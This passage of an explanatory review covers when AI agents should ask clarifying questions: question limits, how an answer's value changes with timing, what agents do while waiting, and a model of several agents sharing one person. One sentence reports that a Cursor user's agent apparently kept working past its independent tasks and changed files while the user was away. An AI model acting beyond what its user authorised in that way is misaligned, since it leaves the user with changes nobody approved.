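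The review step can also block important questions. In product search, it sometimes treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. A page may list the waist sizes in stock, for instance, but the agent still has to ask which one the shopper wants. About 95% of the questions the reviewer blocked there concerned requirements the shopper hadn't yet revealed. When the reviewer had to give a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the user, reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2 points with three GPT models. The researchers applied this rule only to product search because it had seemed to lower reward on the shop's customer-service tasks during development.

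Zhang and colleagues exempted requests that the company's policy requires, such as checking a customer's identity or getting confirmation before changing an order. A message that combined a required request with an optional question still counted. Exempt requests make up a large part of what customers have to answer. Under the limits, agents sent about 3.7 exempt requests per session, more than the 2.8 optional ones they sent without a limit. If each exempt request also used one unit of attention, the limits would reduce the total attention used by 17% to 38% instead of 36% to 73%.

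The exemption covers only the requests that somebody thought to put in the policy. No policy would mention the importer's fallback price, so a question about it would count towards the limit even if a wrong guess could put forty products on sale for free. The average reward doesn't reflect how much a mistake costs either, because a minor mistake can fail a task just as completely as an expensive one. Ta and colleagues note that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

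A developer could deal with this by letting an agent that has used up its questions file a blocker report when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Zhang and colleagues' customer-service agents didn't have that option. Once they reached the limit, the scaffold sent them an instruction to continue with the information they had, the policy's defaults and their own judgement. If an agent kept trying to ask, the scaffold eventually replaced its message with a fixed statement that the agent couldn't make further progress. The customer would then know that the agent was stuck, but not what it had needed to ask.

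## When in a long task is an answer still useful?

An agent that may ask only one or two questions has to decide when to use them. If the retailer's agent learns near the end of its run that it should replace an unreadable price with yesterday's, it has to change a few lines. But it may have to start again if it learns that late that the retailer wanted the price lists in its accounting system rather than its shop.

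Usage data can't show how much a delay in asking hurts an agent's work, because agents that ask early may simply be better agents. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), by a team at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, avoided this problem by not letting the agent decide when to ask.

### Supplying the answer at a fixed point

The team used 84 incomplete tasks from the benchmark that Pu and colleagues built: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. They switched off the question tool and inserted the missing information as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the run. For comparison, agents also attempted each task with complete instructions from the start, and without ever receiving the missing information. Four models attempted the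 MCP-Atlas tasks and three attempted the others, with three attempts per condition, for a total of 6,048 runs.

The percentages are of the average number of actions the same model needed when it had complete instructions. In a task that took 20 actions, the message came at action 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18. In short tasks, different percentages could fall on the same action. If a task took six actions, the 10% and 30% messages both came at the first action, and if a software task took only one, the messages for all five percentages came at that action.

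As in the original benchmark, the missing information was a goal (such as the file format), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (such as a date range) or context. The retailer's fallback price is probably a constraint.

### Work that depends on a wrong guess

The team expected late answers to be worth less because an answer can only improve work that doesn't yet depend on a wrong assumption. They express this as a limit:

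VoI_d(t) ≤ VoI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t))

Here *d* is the kind of information, VoI_d(0) is the value of getting it at the start, and VoI_d(t) is its value at step *t*. C_d(t) is the agent's commitment, the share of its actions so far that depend on that information. If an answer at the start would have raised the success rate by 40 points, and three quarters of the agent's actions so far depend on that information, the answer can now add at most 10 points.

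An answer probably loses value faster when the agent commits sooner to work that the answer would change. Answers about the goal should lose value quickly, because almost everything an agent does follows from its goal. Answers about context should too. Answers about inputs should lose value more gradually, because they affect only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find the right source by exploring. Learning about a constraint late could be disruptive, because the agent may have to repair work that already breaks the rule.

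The inequality assumes that agents can't undo their actions. That is true of an email to a customer, but an agent can usually rewrite a file. Also, by the model's definition, commitment reaches 100% after the first action if every action depends on the goal, so an answer about the goal should be worthless from then on. In the experiment, it still had nearly all its value after the first action or two. The model makes more sense if commitment means the share of the whole task that the agent can no longer correct. The team didn't measure commitment, so the results test only the predicted shape of the decline in value.

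### What the answers were worth

The table shows pass@3 for the three main kinds of information. A pair is one task attempted by one model.

| Missing information | Pairs | No answer | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 18 | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input | 28 | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
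| Constraint | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 21 | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input | 24 | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint | 31 | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 65 | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Input | 50 | 19% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 29% |

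On MCP-Atlas, answers about the goal helped almost as much as complete instructions when they came 10% of the way through the task. By 30%, three quarters of the benefit was gone, and by 70% the answers no longer helped. The team concludes that agents should clarify the goal within their first few actions, while information about inputs stays useful until about the midpoint.

The evidence for that contrast is weak. On MCP-Atlas, input answers given 30% or 50% of the way through the task raised success from 33% to 36%, less than one extra pair out of 28. Input answers provided 54% of the gain from complete instructions when given at the 10% point and 13% at the 30% point, while goal answers provided 95% and 25%. Input answers held up better on SWE-Bench Pro, where they still added 16 points at the midpoint, but goal answers also held up better there.

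The type of task seems to matter at least as much as the type of information. An answer about the goal that arrived 90% of the way through the task was useless on MCP-Atlas but added 25 points on SWE-Bench Pro. MCP-Atlas tasks are short and usually have one correct approach, so choosing the wrong tools at the start wastes most of the run, while code is easier to revise. Some of the difference may also come from very short software tasks, in which a "late" answer arrived at the first action.

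For constraints, the effect of timing could be measured only on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents did better with complete instructions and about half of that benefit remained at the 90% point. On MCP-Atlas, agents did no better with complete instructions than without the constraints, so the flat results there aren't evidence about timing. On TheAgentCompany, no agent passed any of the constraint tasks in any condition.

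All these samples are small. The 18 goal pairs on MCP-Atlas could come from as few as five tasks, and the fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of five pairs. The SWE-Bench Pro counts, including context, add up to 88, but 18 tasks and three models make only 54 pairs, so tasks with two missing pieces must appear under more than one heading. This makes the kinds harder to compare. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the team found a significant benefit only for goal and constraint answers up to the 30% point, and only in tasks that agents couldn't complete without those answers.

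The team also argues that these timing effects depend mainly on the task rather than the model, because the tasks fall in a similar order when ranked by each model's results. On TheAgentCompany, the similarity between pairs of models' rankings was 0.78 to 0.87, where 1 means identical. But the same tasks can be hard for two models even if an answer helps them at different times. The rankings were also most similar on TheAgentCompany, where timing made very little difference.

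A late answer can waste work even when the agent recovers. The team counted actions that the agent took before the answer arrived but that were absent from the run with complete instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, these rose from 0.7 actions when the answer came 10% of the way through to 10.4 when it came at 90%. The count is an upper limit on waste because some of those actions were useful. For example, an agent that searches a database for the right table also learns how the database works.

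### Is a late answer worse than none?

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* has 22 results, including those for context, for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through a task. Agents did better than with no answer in 12 of them, the same in four and worse in six. These results don't support the abstract's claim that any kind of answer does more harm than good after the midpoint.

Most of the six differences are tiny, and only two exceed four points. Those two are for input answers at 90% on MCP-Atlas (25% against 33%, a gap of about two pairs) and context answers at 70% on the same benchmark (only five pairs in total). Constraint answers at 90% on SWE-Bench Pro gave 68% against 56%. That gap is only about four pairs, so it is modest evidence that late answers help, but it points the opposite way from the abstract.

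Late answers can sometimes do harm. In one office task, agents were halfway through a budget report when they learned that the figures should be in thousands. They tried to rescale the existing numbers and sometimes introduced rounding errors that lowered their scores.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, found large benefits from late information on 165 web tasks. In one task, the agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user adds that the trip should start from Randyland, a local attraction. The researchers sent updates like this at four points, measured against the length of a run without the update:

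| Model | No update | At 20% | At 40% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 47% | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 47% | 44% | 41% | 42% |

Opus did best when the update came latest, and Sonnet lost only a few points. The researchers conclude that smaller models cope worse with late updates, but several rows of results for those models are identical to another model's, which suggests a copying error. A late answer helps only if the agent also corrects what it has already done. When an agent failed the Randyland task, it acknowledged the update but left the old starting point in the route planner, so it reported the wrong times.

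### When models chose to ask

The PricewaterhouseCoopers team also ran 300 sessions in which agents could decide when to ask. Three models each attempted seven incomplete office tasks from TheAgentCompany, with 100 sessions per model.

| Model | Ask rate | Questions | Average position of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the way through | 3% |
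| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | – | not reported |

The prompt warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to use the tool to get it, but didn't say when to ask. Gemini's rate of zero is therefore more striking than it would be without this prompt, and the other two models would probably ask less often without it.

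According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, none of the models asked at the best time. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet asked about goals much too late, though still within the suggested window for questions about input. But the suggested window for goal questions depends heavily on the MCP-Atlas results. On TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place, agents that received goal information 10% of the way through a task succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 12% for agents that received no answer. Asking earlier might have saved some work, but there is no evidence that it would have led to more completed tasks.

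Sonnet's higher success rate probably had more to do with how well it handled the tasks. The team suggests that better questions may explain the difference, but that is unlikely because the simulated user supplied all the missing information whatever the agent asked. Sonnet also asked nothing in 77 of its 100 sessions, and GPT-5.2's questions look more specific in the team's own examples.

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones do far better on HiL-Bench. Newer models may also time their requests for help differently, but these sessions can't show how.

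### Looking around before asking

Asking at the very start also has a drawback, because the agent doesn't yet know what is missing. When Elfeki and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the databases on HiL-Bench, its blocker recall fell from 63% to 11%. An agent that had to ask all its questions before opening a file would miss most of the gaps in tasks like these.

This doesn't mean the agent should wait until halfway through. The test compared full access with none, so it doesn't show how much exploration an agent needs. Reading a database schema or searching a codebase commits the agent to very little. The retailer's agent could read the code, configuration and sample price lists, discover that nothing defines the fallback, and ask before it writes the importer. It might have used a third of its actions by then, but almost none of its work would depend on a guess.

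Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested something close to this on 100 software projects. They based the projects on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A language model played the client and knew the full requirements. In one version, the agent inspected the files and asked as many questions as it liked, then wrote the software without further contact. In the other, it could alternate between asking and coding. The table shows the share of projects that passed every acceptance test:

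| Model | No client | Questions and coding mixed | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

With Luna, 30 projects passed only when the questions came first, and seven passed only when the agent could mix the two. With Flash, the numbers were 29 and three. These gaps are much larger than most in the forced-answer experiment.

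Agents that mixed questions and coding also understood the client's requirements less well. When the researchers quizzed them, Luna scored 59%, compared with 72% when it had asked first, and Flash scored 51%, compared with 73%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers as both accumulated in the record of the run. A separate phase for questions may also make agents more thorough, because they have to decide that they know enough before they start building, whereas agents that can always ask later may never ask.

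Both models were among the weakest of the nine in the study, and stronger models may be better at revising their work. Mixing questions and coding was still much better than having no client to ask, so the result doesn't show that developers should forbid late questions.

Even the agents that asked questions before coding stopped asking too soon. Across the nine models, they had typically heard only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements in full when they began. Human clients and freelancers don't settle everything at the start either. In the real conversations behind these projects, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter.

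Another reason to ask as soon as a gap is clear is that an agent that still has unrelated work can do it while waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* derives this reason from a mathematical model.

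## What happens to a long task while the agent waits?

At two in the morning, the retailer's agent asks which fallback price to use, and the pricing manager sees and answers the question at nine. The seven hours between the request and the answer are the response latency. In the meantime, the agent could halt, work on something else, act on a default, save its state and shut down, or end the run with a report. The scaffold's developer usually decides which of these the agent can do.

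### What an agent can do when nobody answers

The simplest scaffolds halt the agent. In the Claude Agent SDK, the function that shows the user a question can stay pending indefinitely, and the agent does nothing until it returns. Halting keeps the agent from building on a wrong guess, but it is slow, and the program has to keep running until the person answers. If the machine restarts before then, the question may be lost. The person also has to find out that an agent is waiting. Anthropic lets developers add a hook, which is code that runs at a set point, to send a Slack message, an email or a push notification when Claude needs approval.

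For longer waits, a different hook can return "defer" before the tool runs. The process then exits, and the developer can resume it later from the saved session. LangGraph's `interrupt` function also saves a run until someone replies. Some companies already have workflow engines, such as Temporal, that keep long processes going through crashes and delays.

A saved run can go out of date. If a colleague changes a configuration file after the agent has read it, the saved session still contains the old version, so the agent should reread anything its next step depends on. Resuming can also repeat an action. If the agent emailed a supplier just after its last save, it may send the email again. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* guards against one version of this problem by giving every message a unique identifier and rejecting any message whose identifier has already been used.

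An agent that keeps working wastes less time. The importer needs code to download files, match product codes and log errors, none of which depends on the fallback price. But the agent may misjudge which work is independent. If it designs a price table that requires a price for every product, it makes "leave the price blank" harder to implement before anyone has chosen an answer. The agent also has to stop when the independent work runs out. The Cursor user's agent apparently didn't, and the user came back after ten minutes to find changed files.

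An agent can limit its wait by attaching a timed default to its question, as CHAP allows. In one of the protocol's examples, a company's HR bot can't determine whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. It asks the HR team to choose "yes", "no" or "case by case" by five o'clock, with "case by case" as the default. This is a good default because it doesn't commit the company to either policy. The sample code adds the answer to the bot's knowledge base only if a person gave it, so the default doesn't become a rule when nobody replies.

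A default that is easy to undo may be better than the answer the agent thinks most likely. For the importer, skipping the product and listing it for review would be easier to undo than setting its price to zero. A longer deadline makes the default less likely to take effect. If the pricing manager has a 25% chance of being available in any half-hour, the default will take effect 32% of the time with a two-hour deadline and 10% with a four-hour one. The agent should state in its final message that nobody answered, or the retailer may assume somebody chose the value.

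The problem of slow human replies predates language models. In *Towards adjustable autonomy for the real world* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe modelled agents that hand control to a person but can revise the transfer later. According to the summary in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, their model accounts for uncertain response times and the effect on the rest of the team. A timed default is a simple version of this approach, in which the agent hands over a decision and takes it back if no one replies by the deadline.

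Finally, the agent can file a blocker report and end the run. The report can go to someone other than the user, but the task stays stopped until somebody picks it up, and that person may have to start a new run that rereads everything. In CHAP, whoever takes over unfinished work has to accept it first, and the handoff message includes the current status, the next action and any blockers. In an example from a support desk, the outgoing shift lead hands over three tickets and warns that an agent's draft for one of them quotes an outdated shipping policy. Without that warning, the next shift might approve the draft.

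A scaffold can combine several of these options. The importer's agent could ask its question, write everything that doesn't depend on the answer, then save its state and exit.

### How long do people take to answer?

If most answers arrive within a minute, halting is fine. If they take all night, it isn't. The available figures measure this only indirectly.

*TraceLab* (2026) found that half of coding agents' waits for a person lasted less than 1.4 minutes, and 90% lasted less than 20.6 minutes. But these waits made up 92.3% of the total time that sessions were open, because people left a few sessions open for hours or days. With every gap capped at one hour, the share fell to 64.3%.

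These gaps between requests to the agent include time after it had finished, when the person was reading the result, thinking or taking a break, so they don't show how quickly people answer an agent's questions. If answers follow a similar pattern, a scaffold that kept the process running for about 20 minutes before saving and exiting would avoid a restart in about nine out of ten cases.

People who run many agents may be slower to reply. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and concludes that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the study's finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting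 for human input. As in TraceLab, a figure like this depends on how researchers treat sessions that people leave open.

The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has 168 hours, so engineers have to choose what to read, and the agents don't help them much with that choice. One engineer compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

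Some employees have responded by building an agent that sorts the requests from their other agents. The share of interactive Claude sessions spent on this kind of agent management rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Employees also have less time at their desks to answer requests, since the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

An idle agent isn't necessarily a problem. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A paused agent costs little compared with a paused employee, and the pause matters only if somebody needs the result sooner. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) looked at 20 deployed agents in detail and found that only five had to respond in real time. The other 15 could take minutes or more, and seven of those involved human review with relaxed timing. Some deployed agents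 process requests in overnight batches. For agents like these, waiting an hour for an answer may do no harm.

### A model of several agents sharing one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, by Wang, Liu and Wang (October 2026), presents a mathematical model of agents that compete for one person's attention. In its main example, a manager has several agents, each handling a different purchase. Each agent is missing a requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders.

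The model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement, or wait. It can also submit a question, which takes it no time. In each period, the person is available with probability *a* and can answer one question. An agent can keep working or searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. A task is complete when the agent has finished the independent work and has the missing requirement.

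A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimise the expected value of:

total cost = Σ (w × C + c × S + κ × Q) + η × H

The sum covers all the tasks. For each task, C is the number of periods until it is complete, and *w* is the penalty for each period of delay, which is higher for urgent tasks. S is the number of searches, each with a penalty of *c*. Q is the number of questions submitted, each with a penalty of κ for interrupting the person. H is the number of questions the person answers, each with a penalty of η for the time it takes. κ and η are separate because a withdrawn question interrupts the person but doesn't need an answer.

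An agent doesn't know whether the requirement is in the records. Let *p* be the probability that it is, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next search succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, after two to 14%, after three to 8% and after four to 4%. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the requirement was never in the records.

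Suppose an agent has finished its other work, has already asked, and finds that the person isn't available. It should search again if

q(k) × (η + w ÷ a) > c

A successful search saves the person from answering, which is worth η, and saves the agent an average wait of 1/*a* periods, each worth *w*. If η and *w* are both 1 and the person is available half the time (*a* = 0.5), success is worth 1 + 2 = 3. With searches at 0.1 each, the agent should keep searching until five have failed.

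How soon the agent should ask depends on the penalty assigned to interrupting the person. With the other numbers unchanged, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60.

### Why an agent with more to do may ask sooner

Suppose an agent is missing a requirement that only a person can supply, but has four periods of work that don't depend on it. The person is available in a quarter of periods (*a* = 0.25). If the agent asks at once and keeps working, the chance that the person doesn't appear before it finishes is 0.75⁴, or 32%. In that case the agent waits four more periods on average, so the expected total is 4 + 0.32 × 4, or about 5.3 periods.

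Asking early saves time here only if the agent can keep working while it waits. An agent that finishes the work before asking takes 8 periods on average, 4 to work and 4 to wait for the answer. An agent that asks at once but halts until it gets an answer also takes 8.

The same calculation gives these averages for other levels of availability:

| Chance that the person is available in a period | Ask at once and keep working | Ask at once and halt, or ask after the work |
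|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 periods | 5 periods |
| 50% | 4.1 periods | 6 periods |
| 25% | 5.3 periods | 8 periods |
| 10% | 10.6 periods | 14 periods |

If each period lasts half an hour and the manager is available a quarter of the time, an agent finishes about 80 minutes sooner by asking immediately and continuing to work. The manager answers one question either way.

The choice is harder when a search might make the question unnecessary. It may seem that an agent with other work can afford to search first, since its question isn't urgent yet. Wang, Liu and Wang show that the opposite can be true. In one of their examples, the person is available half the time, the records contain the requirement with probability 0.5, and a single search settles whether they do. A search costs 0.1, while a period of delay, an interruption and an answer each cost 1. The model then gives these expected costs:

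| Independent work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work would waste the time spent waiting for a person to answer, so it might as well search. An agent with a unit of work left can do it while the person answers, whereas searching would delay that work. The difference is small in this example, but the reversal is common. With repeated searches allowed, an extra unit of work increased the optimal number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings examined.

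Asking first also depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If it had to stop searching once it asked, the agent with one unit of work should search first. Letting it withdraw the question lowers the expected cost, which includes the person's time, from 3.60 to 3.55, but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A low ask rate is therefore a poor sign that an agent is using people's time well.

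### Whose question should the person answer first?

A simple way to handle several waiting agents is to score each question by its urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer itself. The person then answers the question with the highest score. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no such score is always optimal if it considers only one agent's task at a time.

Their counterexample has three tasks with no independent work left and a person who is always available:

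| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first, because the expected total cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because the total is then 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first. C can't progress without the person, and B almost certainly can't either, so answering A first would keep both B and C waiting. If the person answers B while A searches, A will probably find its own answer, and the person can then help C.

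Calculating the best plan for many agents quickly becomes impractical, so the researchers propose an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates what each task would cost if its agent had a person to itself. Then, for every pair of tasks, it calculates the extra cost of sharing one person:

price of sharing = cost of both tasks with one person − cost of each task with its own person

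Suppose two agents can do nothing until the same person answers them, and that person is available half the time. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a penalty of 2. To estimate the future penalty for a larger group, the policy adds the penalty for each task alone to the sharing penalty for every pair. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future penalties, then recalculates based on what happened.

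### How well the pairwise policy works

Wang, Liu and Wang compared the policy with the optimum on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks. The groups varied in how much independent work the agents had, how often the person was available, how much effort searches took, and how often searches succeeded.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.9% |
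| Plan for each agent as if it had its own person | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 31% | 236% |
| Work until blocked, search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% |

The pairwise policy's average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order. But planning for each agent separately came within 1.2% of the optimum, so most of the improvement over these three rules came from better decisions about when each agent should search, work or ask, and little from coordinating the agents.

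Coordination matters more when more agents rely on the same person. In a separate set of simulations, coordination saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with planning for each agent separately. Agents that plan alone search too little because they ignore that a successful search also frees the person to help the other agents.

The three simple rules are also fairly easy to beat. Two never search, and the third searches or asks only when the agent has no other work left, so the agent can never work while waiting for an answer. A simple rule such as "search once, ask early and keep working" might have done much better, but the study doesn't include one.

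### A small test with language-model agents

Wang, Liu and Wang also tested the policies with agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, but wasn't initially told the longest acceptable delivery time. Its two units of independent work were extracting the current quotes from a list that also contained old ones and calculating each supplier's full cost. A search returned six documents, including decoys such as drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the human and always gave the correct answer.

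Four agents shared this simulated person. The table shows the average cost over ten groups of tasks in each setting:

| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Plan for each agent separately | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
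| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Most of the penalty comes from delay. When the person is always available and every agent asks, the answers arrive in periods one to four. Each task also needs two periods of work, so the tasks finish after 2, 2, 3 and 4 periods, for a total of 11. The four questions and answers add 2.4, bringing the total penalty to 13.4.

The person's availability mattered far more than the choice of policy. Even with the pairwise policy, the cost was two and a half to three times as high when the person was available only a quarter of the time. Coordinating the agents clearly helped only when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive. There, it saved an average of 11.2% compared with planning for each agent separately. The results varied so much between groups that the standard error is about nine percentage points, so these runs alone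 can't establish that the saving is real, but it is close to the 9.4% the mathematical model predicted.

The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times and correctly judged whether each of the 367 searches had found the requirement. Each step was a separate call that received only the information it needed, so the agents couldn't lose track of their work during a long wait. The test therefore shows that language-model agents can carry out such a policy on simple tasks, but not how they handle long or confusing ones.

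### What the model assumes

In the model, every human answer is correct and an agent always knows when a search has succeeded. In practice, the pricing manager might give the wrong rule, so a person's answer would be worth less. The agent might also find an old document that contradicts the current one, so a search could do harm.

The policy also needs to know how likely the records are to contain the answer, how reliable a search is and how often the person is available. When Wang, Liu and Wang gave it wrong values, its average cost was at most 0.74% above the optimum, but in the worst case it was 10.3% above. When the policy underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, planning for each agent separately worked slightly better. A company could estimate availability from past response times if it recorded them.

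Treating each period as independent is less realistic. Under that assumption, with *a* = 0.25, the chance that a person is unavailable for 16 periods in a row is about 1%. But if a period is half an hour, 16 periods are eight hours, and the person is unavailable for that long every night while asleep. People also tend to answer several questions when they sit down to work, but the model allows only one answer per period. If five agents are stuck and the person is available a quarter of the time, the agents wait 12 periods on average in the model. They would wait an average of only four if the person answered all five questions at the first opportunity.

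Agents in the model never act on a guess, so the model can't show when a timed default is better than waiting. For the importer, that would depend on how long the manager takes to reply and on the risk of a wrong guess. Wang, Liu and Wang suggest adding guesses and rework to the model.

### Benchmarks that answer at once

In most benchmarks, including HiL-Bench and LHAW, simulated people answer immediately. The scores therefore don't reflect the time an agent would save with a real person by asking early and continuing to work, rather than halting at every question.

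Some experiments come closer to measuring how much waiting harms an agent's work. The PricewaterhouseCoopers team delayed its answers, but the agents kept working instead of waiting. In the quiz study by You and colleagues, the models lost points for waiting but didn't actually wait. The supplier test varied how often a person was available, but a script played that person.

None of these experiments measures how well an agent resumes a saved run after a night, how often it misjudges which work is independent, or how often a timed default turns out to be wrong. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same tasks, delaying the answers by a minute, an hour or a night, and comparing halting, continuing, using a default, and saving and exiting. They would need to record the total time, the person's time and how much work the agent had to redo. To set realistic delays, they would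 also need to know how long people take to answer agents' questions. The companies that make coding agents could calculate this from when each question appears and when the user answers it.
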